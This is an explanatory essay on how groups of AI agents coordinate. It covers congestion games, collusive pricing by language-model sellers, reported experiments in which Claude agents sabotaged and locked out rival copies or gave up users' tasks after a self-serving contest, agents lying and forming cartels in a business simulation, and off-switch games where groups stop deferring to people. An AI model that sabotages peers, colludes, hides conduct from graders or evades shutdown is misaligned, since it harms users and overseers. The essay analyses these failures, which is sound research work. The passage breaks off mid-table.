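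Lecture notes from Georgia Tech include a theorem by Roughgarden and Tardos that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. It can be higher when travel times rise more steeply. If Pigou's narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, everyone would still use it and spend an hour, but the best split of drivers between the two roads would average 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy would be about 3.5.

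These figures assume that each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. When there are so few drivers that each one has a noticeable effect, the worst case for linear roads rises to 5/2. But *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games* (2017) shows that a ratio above 4/3 becomes very unlikely when many drivers make randomly chosen journeys.

Coordination can help even if it doesn't include everyone. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) discusses a related measure, the price of collusion, which is the worst equilibrium cost after players form coalitions divided by the worst equilibrium cost without coalitions. A value below 1 means that coalitions lower this cost for the players as a whole. Suppose two taxi companies each control half the cars on Pigou's roads. Each company wants to limit delays to its own cars, so it sends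 only two thirds of them down the narrow road. The average trip falls from 60 minutes to about 47, close to the best possible 45, and the price of collusion is 7/9.

A single planner for all the cars may not produce the best outcome. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025), in *When Competition Helps*, point out that vehicles must have no incentive to leave their assigned routes, and that several companies may be planning routes at once. They designed a routing mechanism for Pigou's roads in which reaching the best outcome requires competition between planners.

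### When adding agents reduces waste

Valizadeh, Zhang and Mubin (2026), in *Autonomy with structural task allocation games*, describe cases where waste falls as more self-interested agents compete. In their games, each agent chooses a path, which is a sequence of dependent tasks, through a network of tasks and tries to maximise its own reward. Since these games are about value rather than cost, the price of anarchy is the best possible total value divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. They prove that it is never more than 2. In specific domains, it approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

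In a simpler example, one task is worth 10 and another is worth 4, and agents that choose the same task split its value equally. Two agents will both choose the first task, because half of 10 is more than 4. They produce 10 when they could have produced 14, so the price of anarchy is 1.4. A third agent would get only 3.3 from joining them, so it takes the second task, which raises the total to 14 and lowers the price of anarchy to 1.

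This works because crowding onto a task doesn't reduce its total value. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, each extra car slows down the others, and the price of anarchy stays at 4/3 even with millions of drivers. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2026) gives similar conditions for a different kind of game, where selfish choices by many agents come close to the best outcome if the options are about equally good and none is saturated. Without such conditions, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) likewise distinguishes kinds of "largeness" that reduce inefficiency from kinds that don't. Having many agents is therefore not enough to make independence safe, particularly if they are competing for something scarce.

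### A job queue and a fishery

Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent's behaviour makes sense on its own. If the system picks requests more or less at random, an agent that doubles its requests nearly doubles its chance of getting a slot. When every agent does this, none gains and the system has to reject more requests. Copies of one model are especially likely to adopt the same tactic. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the price of anarchy is unknown. The run it describes may also have been extreme.

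Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents can agree on rules might help, though this would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Another of its experiments suggests that communication alone is not enough. Agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

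A fishing simulation from the MIT Media Lab tested a more structured kind of communication. Chopra (2026), in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, had six identical agents run fishing companies for 35 rounds. Each agent decided how many boats to send out and tried to maximise its own catch. Chopra changed only the way the agents coordinated:

- In the first version, agents told each other their decisions and their reasoning.
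- In the second, each agent also sent a "sensitivity", a statement of how its decision would change if conditions changed. For example, it might say that it could afford to fish less if others did too. Software called the Ripple Effect Protocol combined the sensitivities from an agent's neighbours and used them to adjust the guidance it gave that agent for its next decision. There was no central controller.

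| | Decisions and reasoning only | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Fish caught | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |
| Fish left | 29 | 701 |

Both groups overfished at first and cut the fish population from about 2,500 to under 200. In the first group, most agents later held back, but at different times, and a single company that sharply increased its catch could undo the recovery. Agents using the protocol held back at about the same time, so the fish recovered. Companies in that group caught 30 per cent more because a larger population produces more young. If the sea can hold 2,500 fish and the population grows logistically, 701 fish add about 18 times as many per round as 29 fish do.

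These results are less certain than the large differences suggest. Chopra is the lead author of the protocol, and the article promotes it. The article does not state how many times the simulation ran, so chance could account for some of the difference. The protocol also did less well in an earlier version of the game with 12 agents, eight seasons and five trials (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *Ripple Effect Protocol*). It kept the fish above a critical level for about two more seasons, but they still ran out.

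The 2025 paper also assumes that no agent is malicious. An agent could say it will limit its fishing if others do, wait until they have, and then send out every boat. Fishing companies have a clear incentive to do this, so a protocol that relies on honest signals may fail where it is most needed.

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) provides independent evidence for the more general claim that the rules of interaction matter. It describes a small market with fixed agents and payoffs but five different sets of trading rules. Changing the rules altered the outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did.

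### A town economy of 100 agents

Agents in a market can coordinate through prices and wages without talking to each other. A café that is short of staff, for example, can raise wages to attract workers from elsewhere. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested whether language-model agents use these signals. It simulated a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked and shopped, and some owned businesses and could set their prices and wages. The researchers tracked every rupee across 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

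When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.62-fold. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. But total wages rose only 3 per cent, which could be due to chance, so the ratio of wages to revenue fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Owners changed the prices of only about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 items on sale.

Agents also spent very little of the money given directly to them. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7 per cent of it almost two weeks later. People typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

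Agents in the town barely reacted to each other, unlike those in the job queue, who got in each other's way. In a typical run, agents in the town used the price-setting tool about 18 times in 28,000 actions. It is harder to say how much this hurt them, because the researchers did not calculate how well the town could have done, and customers benefited from prices that stayed low.

The platform's design also explains some of the result. Every item started with a price, so owners never had to set one. About 97 per cent of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited simultaneous conversations. Replacing the main model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen, with a smaller one from OpenAI changed every outcome the researchers measured, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economic outcomes. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages,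 but they did not test this. Such a test would show whether the agents were unable to respond or just did not think of it.

### Sellers that stop competing

In the queue and the fishery, agents would have gained from cooperating and nobody else would have lost, but cooperation can also cause harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways for groups of agents to fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is that failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation in settings such as markets, where it harms outsiders or defeats the purpose for which people deployed the agents.

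Anthropic tested for collusion with a pricing game. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down to about the wholesale level. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

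When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, since identical sellers competing fiercely would also charge the same price. The price level would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report it.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, provides such figures from a larger experiment with markets of four sellers. The sellers couldn't communicate and saw only past prices and their own sales and profits. They were the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table compares normal competition in this market with pricing that would maximise the sellers' joint profit. The last two rows follow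 from Lee's demand formula.

| | Competition | Highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Price (each unit costs 1.00 to supply) | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per seller | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Potential buyers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% |
| Benefit to buyers | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Benefit to buyers and sellers together | 1.35 | 1.16 |

Lee measured what share of the extra profit from full cooperation the sellers earned. Markets with four copies of Claude earned 79 per cent of it, markets with four copies of Gemini earned 72 per cent, and DeepSeek markets earned 24 per cent. The GPT sellers earned slightly less than they would have under competition, but buyers did not benefit, because the average price of 2.62 was so high that it drove many customers away.

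Using different models did not reliably protect buyers, since mixed markets were not significantly less collusive overall than single-model markets. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together got 92 per cent of the extra profit, while markets with one seller of each model got only 2 per cent.

It is unclear what kept the prices high. If three sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and the others' profits fall to 0.08 each. Economists usually expect the threat of retaliation to deter such cuts, but after the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their own price in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts. High prices may therefore have lasted because few sellers tried to undercut, rather than because sellers feared retaliation.

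This is difficult for regulators, because competition law generally requires an agreement between the sellers. Blame is also hard to assign, because the sellers that pushed the price up were not the ones that gained most from it. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle at the highest price, but in mixed markets the Claude and DeepSeek sellers priced just below them and made more money.

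These were small models in an artificial market, but some evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Instructing agents not to collude may not be enough to prevent collusion. In experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee also cites, an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion between pairs of sellers, but a ban in the prompt did not.

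### Who bears the cost

The price of anarchy can support opposite conclusions about Lee's market, depending on whose benefit is counted. Full cooperation gives the sellers about 2.5 times as much as competition does, so independence looks very wasteful if only they are counted. But competition achieves more than 99 per cent of the greatest possible benefit to buyers and sellers together. Moving to the cooperative price would give the sellers 0.48 more in total, but the buyers would lose 0.66.

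A practical test is to ask who loses when the agents act independently, and whether anyone else gains what they lose. On Pigou's roads, drivers lose a quarter of an hour on average and nobody gains it. In the fishery, the companies lose profit, and the people who would have eaten the fish go without. Coordination in these cases recovers what would otherwise be wasted. In Lee's market, most of what the sellers lose by competing goes to buyers as lower prices, so coordination would mainly move that money back to the sellers. A fishery manager therefore has good reason to want the fishery's users to coordinate, while a market regulator has good reason to keep the sellers independent.

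The test applies to what the agents agree on, and the same agents could make both kinds of agreement. Suppose agents from ten funds share a forum. If they use it to take turns searching the regulator's database, every search finishes sooner and nobody outside the group is worse off. If they use it to agree not to bid against each other for a block of shares, the seller gets less money. A rule that ignores what the agents agree on would either prevent both agreements by banning the forum or permit both by allowing it.

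Some agreements are harder to classify. Fishing companies could use a coordination protocol to let the fish population recover, but they could also use it to keep the catch below what the sea can sustain and raise the price. It helps to check whether outsiders end up with more or less. The companies in Chopra's simulation caught more fish when they coordinated, whereas each seller in Lee's market would sell 22 per cent less at the cooperative price. But even an agreement that increases total output can be unfair to newcomers. If the agents in Anthropic's job queue divided all the slots among themselves, the system would run far more smoothly, but an agent that arrived the next day would get nothing.

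## An agent's own instructions against the demands of the group

Agents can also reach agreements at the expense of the people they work for, because joining a group, as Castelfranchi and Falcone noted, both limits an agent and gives it new powers. Suppose the fund makes its news agent the fact-checker for the company analysis. The agent can no longer spend the morning on whichever story looks most promising, because it has to check the other agents' claims by noon. It also has to use the fund's definition of profit, even where it would prefer another. In return, it can see the other agents' sources and send back any section that contains a mistake, neither of which it could do alone.

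This trade is easy to accept when the group changes only how the agent works. The fact-checker has lost some executive autonomy but is still doing what the fund asked. The trade is harder to accept when the group wants an agent to drop its task, because the agent would be giving up a goal that belongs to its principal.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic created a conflict of this kind in its August 2026 study. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model started on separate virtual machines. Each had to migrate the same Python server backend, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each for four hours.

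Agents running every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own versions and sabotaged their rivals' work, for example by shutting down each other's programs and disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: an agent ended the conflict by locking others out.
- Passivity: all the agents but one gave up.
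- Truce: all the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never resolved. In many of the truces, agents left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

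The 98 per cent figure covers only how the conflicts ended, not how the agents behaved before then. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and may take forceful action sooner. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the study, draws a similar conclusion from the ranking of the models. Sonnet 5 came second to Mythos 5 in reaching truces, so the ranking did not simply follow the models' general ability.

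The experiment also can't show how often such conflicts happen. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks deliberately and gave the agents full administrative rights, a combination that would be rare in normal use. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment but does not describe the case.

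Another limit is that each model met only copies of itself. A truce is easier to reach when all three agents tend to offer one and keep it. A Mythos 5 agent that stood down against a model that tends to use force might lose.

### The tournament

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a performance contest between the versions in the three languages, and the winner took over the program. In one, the Rust agent thought of the contest because it expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against appearing to pick the measures that suited Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and gave up what their users had asked for.

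There is a reasonable case for what the agents did. Only one version could run as the backend, so at least two users would be disappointed however the conflict ended. Continuing to fight might have left all three without a working program. The agents replaced sabotage with a contest whose result they could all check, and the losers accepted it. A manager would probably be relieved if three employees stopped fighting over a shared project in this way.

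But the agents chose the test, and it may have had little to do with what the users wanted. A user might choose Go because the company's programmers know it, and would not need a Rust version that runs slightly faster. The agents could have learned this only by asking. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement, but the client decides whether to accept it. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted for their users, under rules that an opposing agent had proposed because they favoured its own side.

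They also gave up more than they had to. Versions of the program in each language could coexist, as the contest showed. The users' instructions conflicted only over which version would replace the original. The losers could have finished their translations on separate copies, left the original program running, and told their users that someone had to choose. This would have ended the sabotage just as well and been easy to reverse.

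The truce was therefore good judgement. The tournament was too, but only as a way of producing evidence for the users, and the agents made a mistake when they treated its result as binding. Anthropic uses these episodes to illustrate a wider trade-off between the benefits of autonomy and people's ability to oversee and correct agents.

### Holding on and giving way

Agents in the experiment failed in two opposite ways. The Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often kept pursuing their task when any sensible user would have wanted them to stop. Anthropic compares this to the request "buy me new shoes", which carries unstated limits on size, price and time. Similarly, a user who asks for a program in Go presumably doesn't want the agent to attack a colleague's work to get it. The losers of the tournament instead gave up the main thing their users had asked for.

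Giving way to another party can do more harm when that party's interests conflict with the principal's. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes two such cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. While negotiating a rental, the model revealed its user's budget and lease constraints. Answering a landlord's questions honestly and helpfully can still cost the tenant money. When giving financial advice, the model changed its recommendations in response to invented endorsements and claims of urgency, even though it had information about how much cash the user needed on hand.

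Clear instructions help only partly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested a prompt with seven rules in order of priority, based on a study of more than 50 failures. With this prompt, a Claude Sonnet model still had a harm rate of 19.4 per cent. The paper also warns against making agents so guarded that they refuse when their own principal asks them to cooperate. If the fund tells the news agent to share its sources with a partner firm, refusing would be disloyal.

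The Mythos 5 episodes suggest that making an agent firmer doesn't always make it less cooperative. The same model sometimes locked out its rivals and sometimes gave up its user's instructions, so it could be too forceful about the means and too flexible about the goal. The fund would want an agent that readily changes its methods to suit its colleagues but doesn't abandon its assignment without permission.

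### What training rewards

Where an agent falls between these failures probably depends partly on its training. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop fixing agents' roles in prompts and train models to coordinate instead. Agents would then learn for themselves how to divide a task and handle conflicts. This makes them more adaptable, but their behaviour is harder to inspect because the fund can discover a learned habit of giving way only by testing for it, not by reading the prompt.

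A year later, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Will Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, considered what such training might do. He found public evidence only of subagent training, which prepares agents to work under an orchestrator, but he expects developers to try more complex kinds. He covers three kinds of training, and the evidence for their effects varies a great deal.

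| What the training rewards | What it might do to an agent | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The group's success | Make it abandon its own task too readily | OpenAI's explanation of one incident |
| Each agent's contribution to the group's work | Make it hide findings and exaggerate its own part | Conjecture |
| Success against other agents, or resistance to them | Make it pursue its task at others' expense | A change in Claude's behaviour when Anthropic changed its training |

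The evidence on cooperative training comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents joined one another in attacking another company's systems. OpenAI believes that subagent training did much to make the agents defer to each other. The company knows its own training methods, so its view deserves some weight, but it is explaining a single event after the fact. Comparing the same model with and without subagent training would be much more convincing. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and he guesses that Anthropic probably uses similar training. If he is wrong about that, subagent training is a less likely explanation for the deference.

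Anderson's concerns about contribution-based training are conjecture, but an example shows how the incentive would work. Suppose a finished valuation earns the fund's agents a reward of 10, and a judge credits the filings agent with half the work, so it receives 5. If it had told the modelling agent about an important footnote early on, the valuation would have been better and earned 12. But the modelling agent would have contributed more by using the footnote, so the filings agent's share would have fallen to a third, or 4. Training on such rewards would teach the filings agent to keep doing its own task but withhold information that would help the other agents.

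The strongest evidence concerns competitive training. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to two parts of the model's training, one specific to business and one meant to make it resist hostile agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. This is close to an experiment, but because both parts were removed together, we can't tell which mattered more. Anderson also suggests, plausibly, that agents trained to resist exploitation may cling to their current goal and become harder to correct, but the vending results do not test this.

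In the migration experiment, Opus 4.8 agents still sabotaged each other, even though the model no longer had the training that Anthropic blamed for the ruthless business behaviour. Competitive training therefore can't be the only source of such conflict. Training that rewards an agent for finishing its task despite obstacles might be enough to cause it, if the agent treats another agent as one more obstacle. Anderson expects overeager agents to clash even in settings meant to be cooperative, but nobody has yet isolated this cause.

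Anderson doubts that having another model grade the agents during training and penalise bad behaviour would be enough. As long as the behaviour also helps agents earn rewards, training could teach them to do it less visibly or to collude in hiding it from the grader.

### Asking a person

An agent that faces a conflict can stop and ask, as many of the agents in Anthropic's experiment eventually did, rather than fight or give way. The main drawback is delay, since waiting for an answer takes away some of the speed that made the agent useful.

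A simple calculation shows when the delay is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the principal would reject the settlement the agents would reach by themselves, and L the cost of undoing it. Let c be the cost of each hour of waiting, and t the number of hours until someone replies. Asking is worthwhile when

pL > ct.

Suppose two analysts at the fund tell their agents to rebuild the same valuation spreadsheet with different forecasting methods. The agents could agree on one method, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the analyst whose method they drop would reject the result, and redoing the work would cost $2,000. The expected cost of choosing without asking the analysts is therefore $600. If waiting costs $50 an hour and a reply takes three hours, asking costs $150 and is better. If the conflict arises in the evening and a reply takes 14 hours, asking costs $700, and the agents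 would do better to choose a method themselves.

The agents can change this result by reducing the cost of waiting. If each keeps working on its own copy of the spreadsheet and leaves only the shared version untouched, waiting might cost $10 an hour. A 14-hour delay then costs $140, and asking is the better choice again. The same approach would have suited the migration experiment. Asking early might also have saved time there, because the newer models took up to two hours to settle most of their conflicts, and a person who replied within a few minutes could have ended many of them sooner.

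The calculation is weak because the agent has to estimate p and may have a stake in the answer. The Rust agent persuaded itself that a contest it expected to win was its "honest best path" to taking over the program. An easy-going agent would make the opposite mistake, underestimating p because it assumes that its user is easy-going too. It is safer to fix some limits in advance. An agent could be free to change its methods, pause its work or propose a compromise, but need its principal's consent to give up its assignment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* similarly argues that the agents doing the work should not decide by consensus whether it meets the user's goal, and that they should not be able to negotiate the limits.

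The agents also need to know whom to ask. If each agent in the migration experiment had asked its own user, it would probably have been told again to use the language in its instructions, whether Rust, Go or TypeScript. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, in which one agent serves several people whose wishes conflict. Without an explicit rule for settling such conflicts, a model may favour whoever uses the most assertive wording or appears most often in the conversation. A rule could give the decision to the person responsible for the shared work, which was the program in the migration experiment and the spreadsheet at the fund. If that person had chosen a language before the migration began, the three agents would have had no reason to fight over it.

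## Whether a group can be switched off when each member can

An agent that asks a person what to do also gives that person a chance to switch it off. Agents with almost any goal have some reason to avoid being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The off-switch game shows when an agent still does better by leaving the decision to a person. This result can fail for a group of agents even when it holds for each member separately.

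### One agent and an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that is considering a single action. The action has some value U to a person, which may be positive or negative. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- Act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. This is worth U.
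- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative.

Deferring therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0, so the same is true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

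The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the better of acting and stopping. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose one of the fund's agents wants to buy shares and believes the purchase is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and stopping is worth 0. Deferring to the analyst is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting, because the analyst's veto prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

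The veto is valuable only because it depends on U. If the analyst allowed 60 per cent of purchases at random, deferring would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the agent would do better to buy the shares without asking.

The result assumes that the person knows U and chooses rationally, that asking does not reduce the payoff, that the agent shares the person's aim, and that there is only one decision to make. If asking reduced the payoff by more than 4 in the example, the agent would act without asking. If the analyst makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. An agent that was 95 per cent sure the purchase was good would defer only to an analyst who was wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an agent that would otherwise act defers only to someone who errs less often than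 it expects to err itself.

Sometimes an agent should not let a person switch it off. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making agents more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because they would defer more but be less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

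Repeating the game can also remove the reason to obey. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider an agent with 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The agent proposes the bad action and the person tells it to switch off. With 99 rounds left, the agent can do better by staying on and proposing the other action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by also letting the person answer "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the agent on. A rational person would then order a shutdown only if the agent had nothing worthwhile left to do, so the agent would have no reason to disobey.

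### Two advertising campaigns

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), describes a game in which each of several agents has its own action and can take it, wait for a person's approval, or switch off. The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. They and the person all receive the same payoff, but they may disagree about how large it will be, and each knows what the others believe.

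The person knows the true values but makes mistakes, mostly when the options are close. When the choice is between allowing one action worth u and stopping it, the person allows it with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes.

An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching itself off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every equilibrium without randomised choices, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

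In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can veto both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's β is 1. Each cell of the table gives agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

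| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching when the other is off. But switching off is never the best choice for either agent, so each has to plan for the other to launch or wait. Agent 1 does better by launching in both cases (−0.10 against −0.18, and 0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but agent 1 launches, so agent 2 launches too (0.10 against 0.03). Both launching is the only equilibrium, and both agents expect less from it than from both waiting.

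### Why the agents stop deferring

When agent 1 is alone, a veto of its campaign protects it from its own mistakes, because nothing runs and the result is worth 0. When agent 2 has launched, the same veto leaves only campaign 2 running, which agent 1 considers a mistake and expects to lose 0.48. Launching campaign 1 would at least take 40 per cent of the budget away from campaign 2.

Agrawal and colleagues make this precise with what they call the marginal contribution principle. If agent 2 acts, what matters to agent 1 is the difference its own campaign makes:

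z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂).

Agent 1 waits exactly when it would wait in a single-agent game with an action worth z. In the single-agent game, an agent whose belief is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ² provably waits if and only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). If μ is positive, waiting helps when the person blocks a bad action and hurts when the person blocks a good one, and the two effects cancel out when μ equals σ²/(2β). The formula explains the choices in the example.

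| | Expected gain from launching | Variance | Limit for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, with the other off | 0.48 | 1 | 0.50 | Wait |
| Agent 1, if agent 2 launches | 0.384 | 0.32 | 0.16 | Launch |
| Agent 2, if agent 1 launches | 0.576 | 0.72 | 0.36 | Launch |

When agent 2 launches, agent 1's expected gain falls by a fifth, but the variance falls by about two thirds. Agent 1 is then more certain that launching is right, so it expects less benefit from the manager's judgement. The manager's options are also closer in value, so the manager is more likely to make mistakes.

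This doesn't happen when the actions' combined value is the sum of their separate values. If running both campaigns were worth u₁ + u₂, z would equal u₁, and agent 1 would face the same choice as when it was alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group with additive values is corrigible if and only if each member is. This holds because the person's decision about one action then doesn't depend on the other, so whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to all three of agent 1's options. The same argument works for any number of agents.

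Agrawal and colleagues need only counterexamples to show that corrigibility doesn't always carry over from individual agents to groups. Suppose an agent acts only if it expects to gain more than 0.50. It expects its own action to be worth 0.4, so it waits when it is alone. But if another agent acts, the two actions together earn a bonus of 0.15, which raises the first agent's expected gain to 0.55, so it acts too. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case, where the values of actions simply add up, "knife-edge" and report similar failures with many other ways of combining values.

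That description is a little too strong, because an agent well inside the limit can tolerate some departure from additivity. An agent that expected only 0.1 from its action would still wait unless the bonus was more than 0.4. Both examples use agents that barely qualify as corrigible.

The advertising example also depends on the manager making mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues note that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the agents know all the values and the manager never errs. The agents don't need to know the values, though, because a manager who always picks the best available outcome does at least as well as an agent acting alone whatever the values are, and therefore on average. With such a manager, agent 1 would wait when agent 2 launches, because it would expect −0.01 from waiting and −0.10 from launching.

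The manager in the example is very unreliable, approving a campaign worth 1 only 73 per cent of the time. By the formula above, if that figure were above about 83 per cent, agent 2 would rather wait when agent 1 launches, so both launching would no longer be an equilibrium.

Agents that work for rival principals can fail for a different reason. An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for approval, each country gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system that thinks the other will wait with probability q expects 6q + 2(1 − q) from waiting and 4q + 3(1 − q) from acting, so it should wait if q is above one third. Reassuring each system that the other will wait could therefore solve the countries'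 problem. Such reassurance would not help the advertising agents unless it changed their beliefs about the campaigns, because agent 1 prefers to launch even if certain that agent 2 will wait.

### Agents that can ask for supervision

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop studied a related game a year earlier in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). Each of two agents can take one of two ordinary actions or ask a person which one to take. The person chooses correctly with some fixed probability, and the agents are unsure which of two games they are playing. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the game corrigible if it has a single equilibrium, in which both agents ask the person.

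This definition does address the group, and some groups satisfy it. In one case, two factory robots need to take different jobs but don't know which robot should take which job. Each robot's best action is the same whatever the other does, and both ask the person when they are uncertain enough and the person is reliable enough.

The results are less reassuring when the robots might be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best action depends on the other's. Both robots still ask under some conditions, but under others a robot becomes less likely to ask as the person becomes more reliable. A designer therefore can't assume that a more reliable supervisor will always make a group more willing to accept supervision.

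Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider a computer network that one agent attacks and another defends, where the defender can ask a person which action to take. If the person is fully rational and on the defender's side, any uncertainty about which action is better gives the defender a reason to ask. If the person chooses at random, asking is never better than acting without asking. This is useful for designing a defender, but it doesn't settle whether a group of corrigible agents can be switched off, because only the defender has to be corrigible. It is also easier for an agent to accept being told which action to take than to accept being switched off.

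### When the person knows less than the agent

In the games described so far, the person knows the true value of every option. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption for a single agent. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely.

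| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

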